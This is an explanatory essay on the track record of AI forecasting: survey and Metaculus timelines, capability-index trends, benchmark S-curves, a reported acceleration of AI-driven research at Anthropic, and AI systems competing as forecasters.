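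Some people have instead expected too much. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and another forecaster's 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. There are seven of these famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and mathematicians had solved only one by then. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who also sits on the institute's panel, compared the groups over 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concludes that the heads of AI companies were the main group to expect too much, and that what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen.

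### Dates for human-level and general AI

Longer-range forecasts cannot be scored yet, but they have changed a lot. AI Impacts, a research project, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. It asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a milestone it calls high-level machine intelligence. In 2022 the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of this by 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, the date for a 50 per cent chance was 2047.

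The same surveys also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The date was 2164 in the first survey and 2116 in the second. The second date is almost seventy years later than the same survey's date for tasks, even though occupations are made up of tasks. Such a large gap between the answers to two similar questions suggests that many researchers had no settled view.

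On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the best-known question about general AI asks when a single system will pass four tests. It must pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, and solve job-interview programming problems. In 2020 the median forecast was about fifty years away, but by early 2025 it had moved to about 2031. A machine could satisfy step 1 and still fail the car test because its robot hands were too clumsy, or pass all four tests without ever having chosen a research question.

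The Forecasting Research Institute's panel uses a stricter definition for white-collar work. A system counts as general AI if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Step 1 requires much less, because a machine could match a good statistician without also outperforming the best tax lawyers. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If most of the panel does agree by then, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

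### A steady trend and sudden abilities

While these dates moved by decades, at least one overall measure rose steadily. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, the combined measure that Cunningham and colleagues used to estimate the feedback, rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. With data up to September 2026, it put the rate since late 2024 at 14 points a year. Extending the first year of that trend in a straight line would have predicted the next year well. Todd writes that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast a rate midway between the old trend and the new one, and his forecasts were too low.

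Scores on a single benchmark can surprise forecasters even when the index rises steadily, because they follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. Suppose the index gains 15 points a year and the odds of solving a problem on the benchmark double with every three points. The odds then rise 32-fold each year, so a score of 2 per cent becomes 40 per cent after one year and 95 per cent after two. FrontierMath scores followed roughly this path, from 2 per cent in late 2024 to 41 per cent at the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

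A forecaster who knows where a benchmark lies on the scale can allow for the curve, but has no such starting point for an ability that nobody has measured. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked over a thousand researchers when AI would solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, and the median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026, though checking the proof may take years. He had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries.

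Social effects depend on what customers buy and what voters notice as well as on what the machines can do, which may be why the 421 forecasters did worse on revenue and public concern than on benchmarks. But the errors were not all in one direction, and most people correctly expected little effect on employment or national income so far.

A forecast can also give the wrong date even when most of its assumptions are right. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast general AI by estimating how much compute it would need and how fast available compute would grow. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blogger's review of her report, finds that most of her assumptions held up but that her date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. According to a passage from the review, quoted by a commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, the main error was her assumption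 that algorithms improved by 30 per cent a year, when the true figure was about 200 per cent. Over ten years, the first rate makes algorithms 14 times as efficient and the second 59,000 times.

### The acceleration reported in November 2026

The public index may look steady partly because outsiders can test only public models. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential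 RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the same pace.

If METR is right, the feedback is probably stronger than earlier estimates suggested, but compute was still growing, so this doesn't prove that progress has passed the tipping point. The estimate is also uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's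 research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. This surprised people who had expected rapid progress. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model put the chance of so large an effect by November at less than 4 per cent. On this measure, actual progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which had looked too fast at the start of the year.

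The group's forecast dates have swung accordingly, and moved later during 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that by April 2026 Kokotajlo had brought his median date for the automation of programming forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. After METR's report, Lifland moved his median date from about 2030 to 2027 for an AI that would be worth more to a company than the best human research team. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI arriving in 2027 below 50 per cent, and warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the date dramatically. The equations for growth near the tipping point are similarly sensitive to small changes.

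### Machines as forecasters

Better machine analysis might also extend how far ahead we can predict, as greater skill does for human forecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen and which would not, as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

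In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver guessed that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen guessed one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. Cowen's guess looks much better so far. In July 2026 the institute found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on ForecastBench, its test of predictions about real events. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants.

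Neither result is conclusive. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies, compares such contests to exhibition matches. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters had beaten individual AI systems in every direct comparison up to May. It adds that claims of parity often rest on questions whose answers were already known, and that nobody has reliably reproduced parity on questions that are still open. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions with known outcomes are mostly short-range. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but the point is fair, since matching people at predictions a few weeks ahead does not extend how far ahead anyone can predict.

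Machines have also been weaker at conditional questions, such as how a new law would change the crime rate. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

AI progress seems to be especially hard to forecast, even for AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* calls the field a "forecasting anomaly". In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before and adjust a little for the current case. In AI, people who trusted a general theory, such as that more compute reliably brings more ability, have often done better.

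### Whether forecasts are getting worse

Forecasts of AI progress have not clearly become less accurate. Forecasters did badly in 2022, rather well on benchmarks for 2025, and badly again on several questions in 2026, but these were different people answering different questions. Most of the errors were in the same direction, which suggests a bias that forecasters can correct. Todd says his forecasts improved once he accepted the faster trend and allowed for the S-shaped curves. The many misses may also reflect only a few independent mistakes, because AI abilities tend to improve together.

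A modest version of the worry has better support. If Anthropic now makes two years' progress in one, a forecast for next year has to cover as much change as a two-year forecast used to. That would roughly halve how far ahead people can predict its models, without any sudden break.

Every forecast with a known outcome concerns machines that people designed, tested and decided how to use. Vinge expects prediction to fail because other minds will take over those decisions, and no forecaster has yet had to deal with that. A good record before the tipping point would therefore not guarantee success after it, and forecasts could succeed even after a bad record if growth settled at a limit that is easier to predict than the rise. Forecasters have so far had months or years after each surprise to find out what they got wrong. If a year's progress took only a month, they might not have time to correct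 one forecast before the next surprise.
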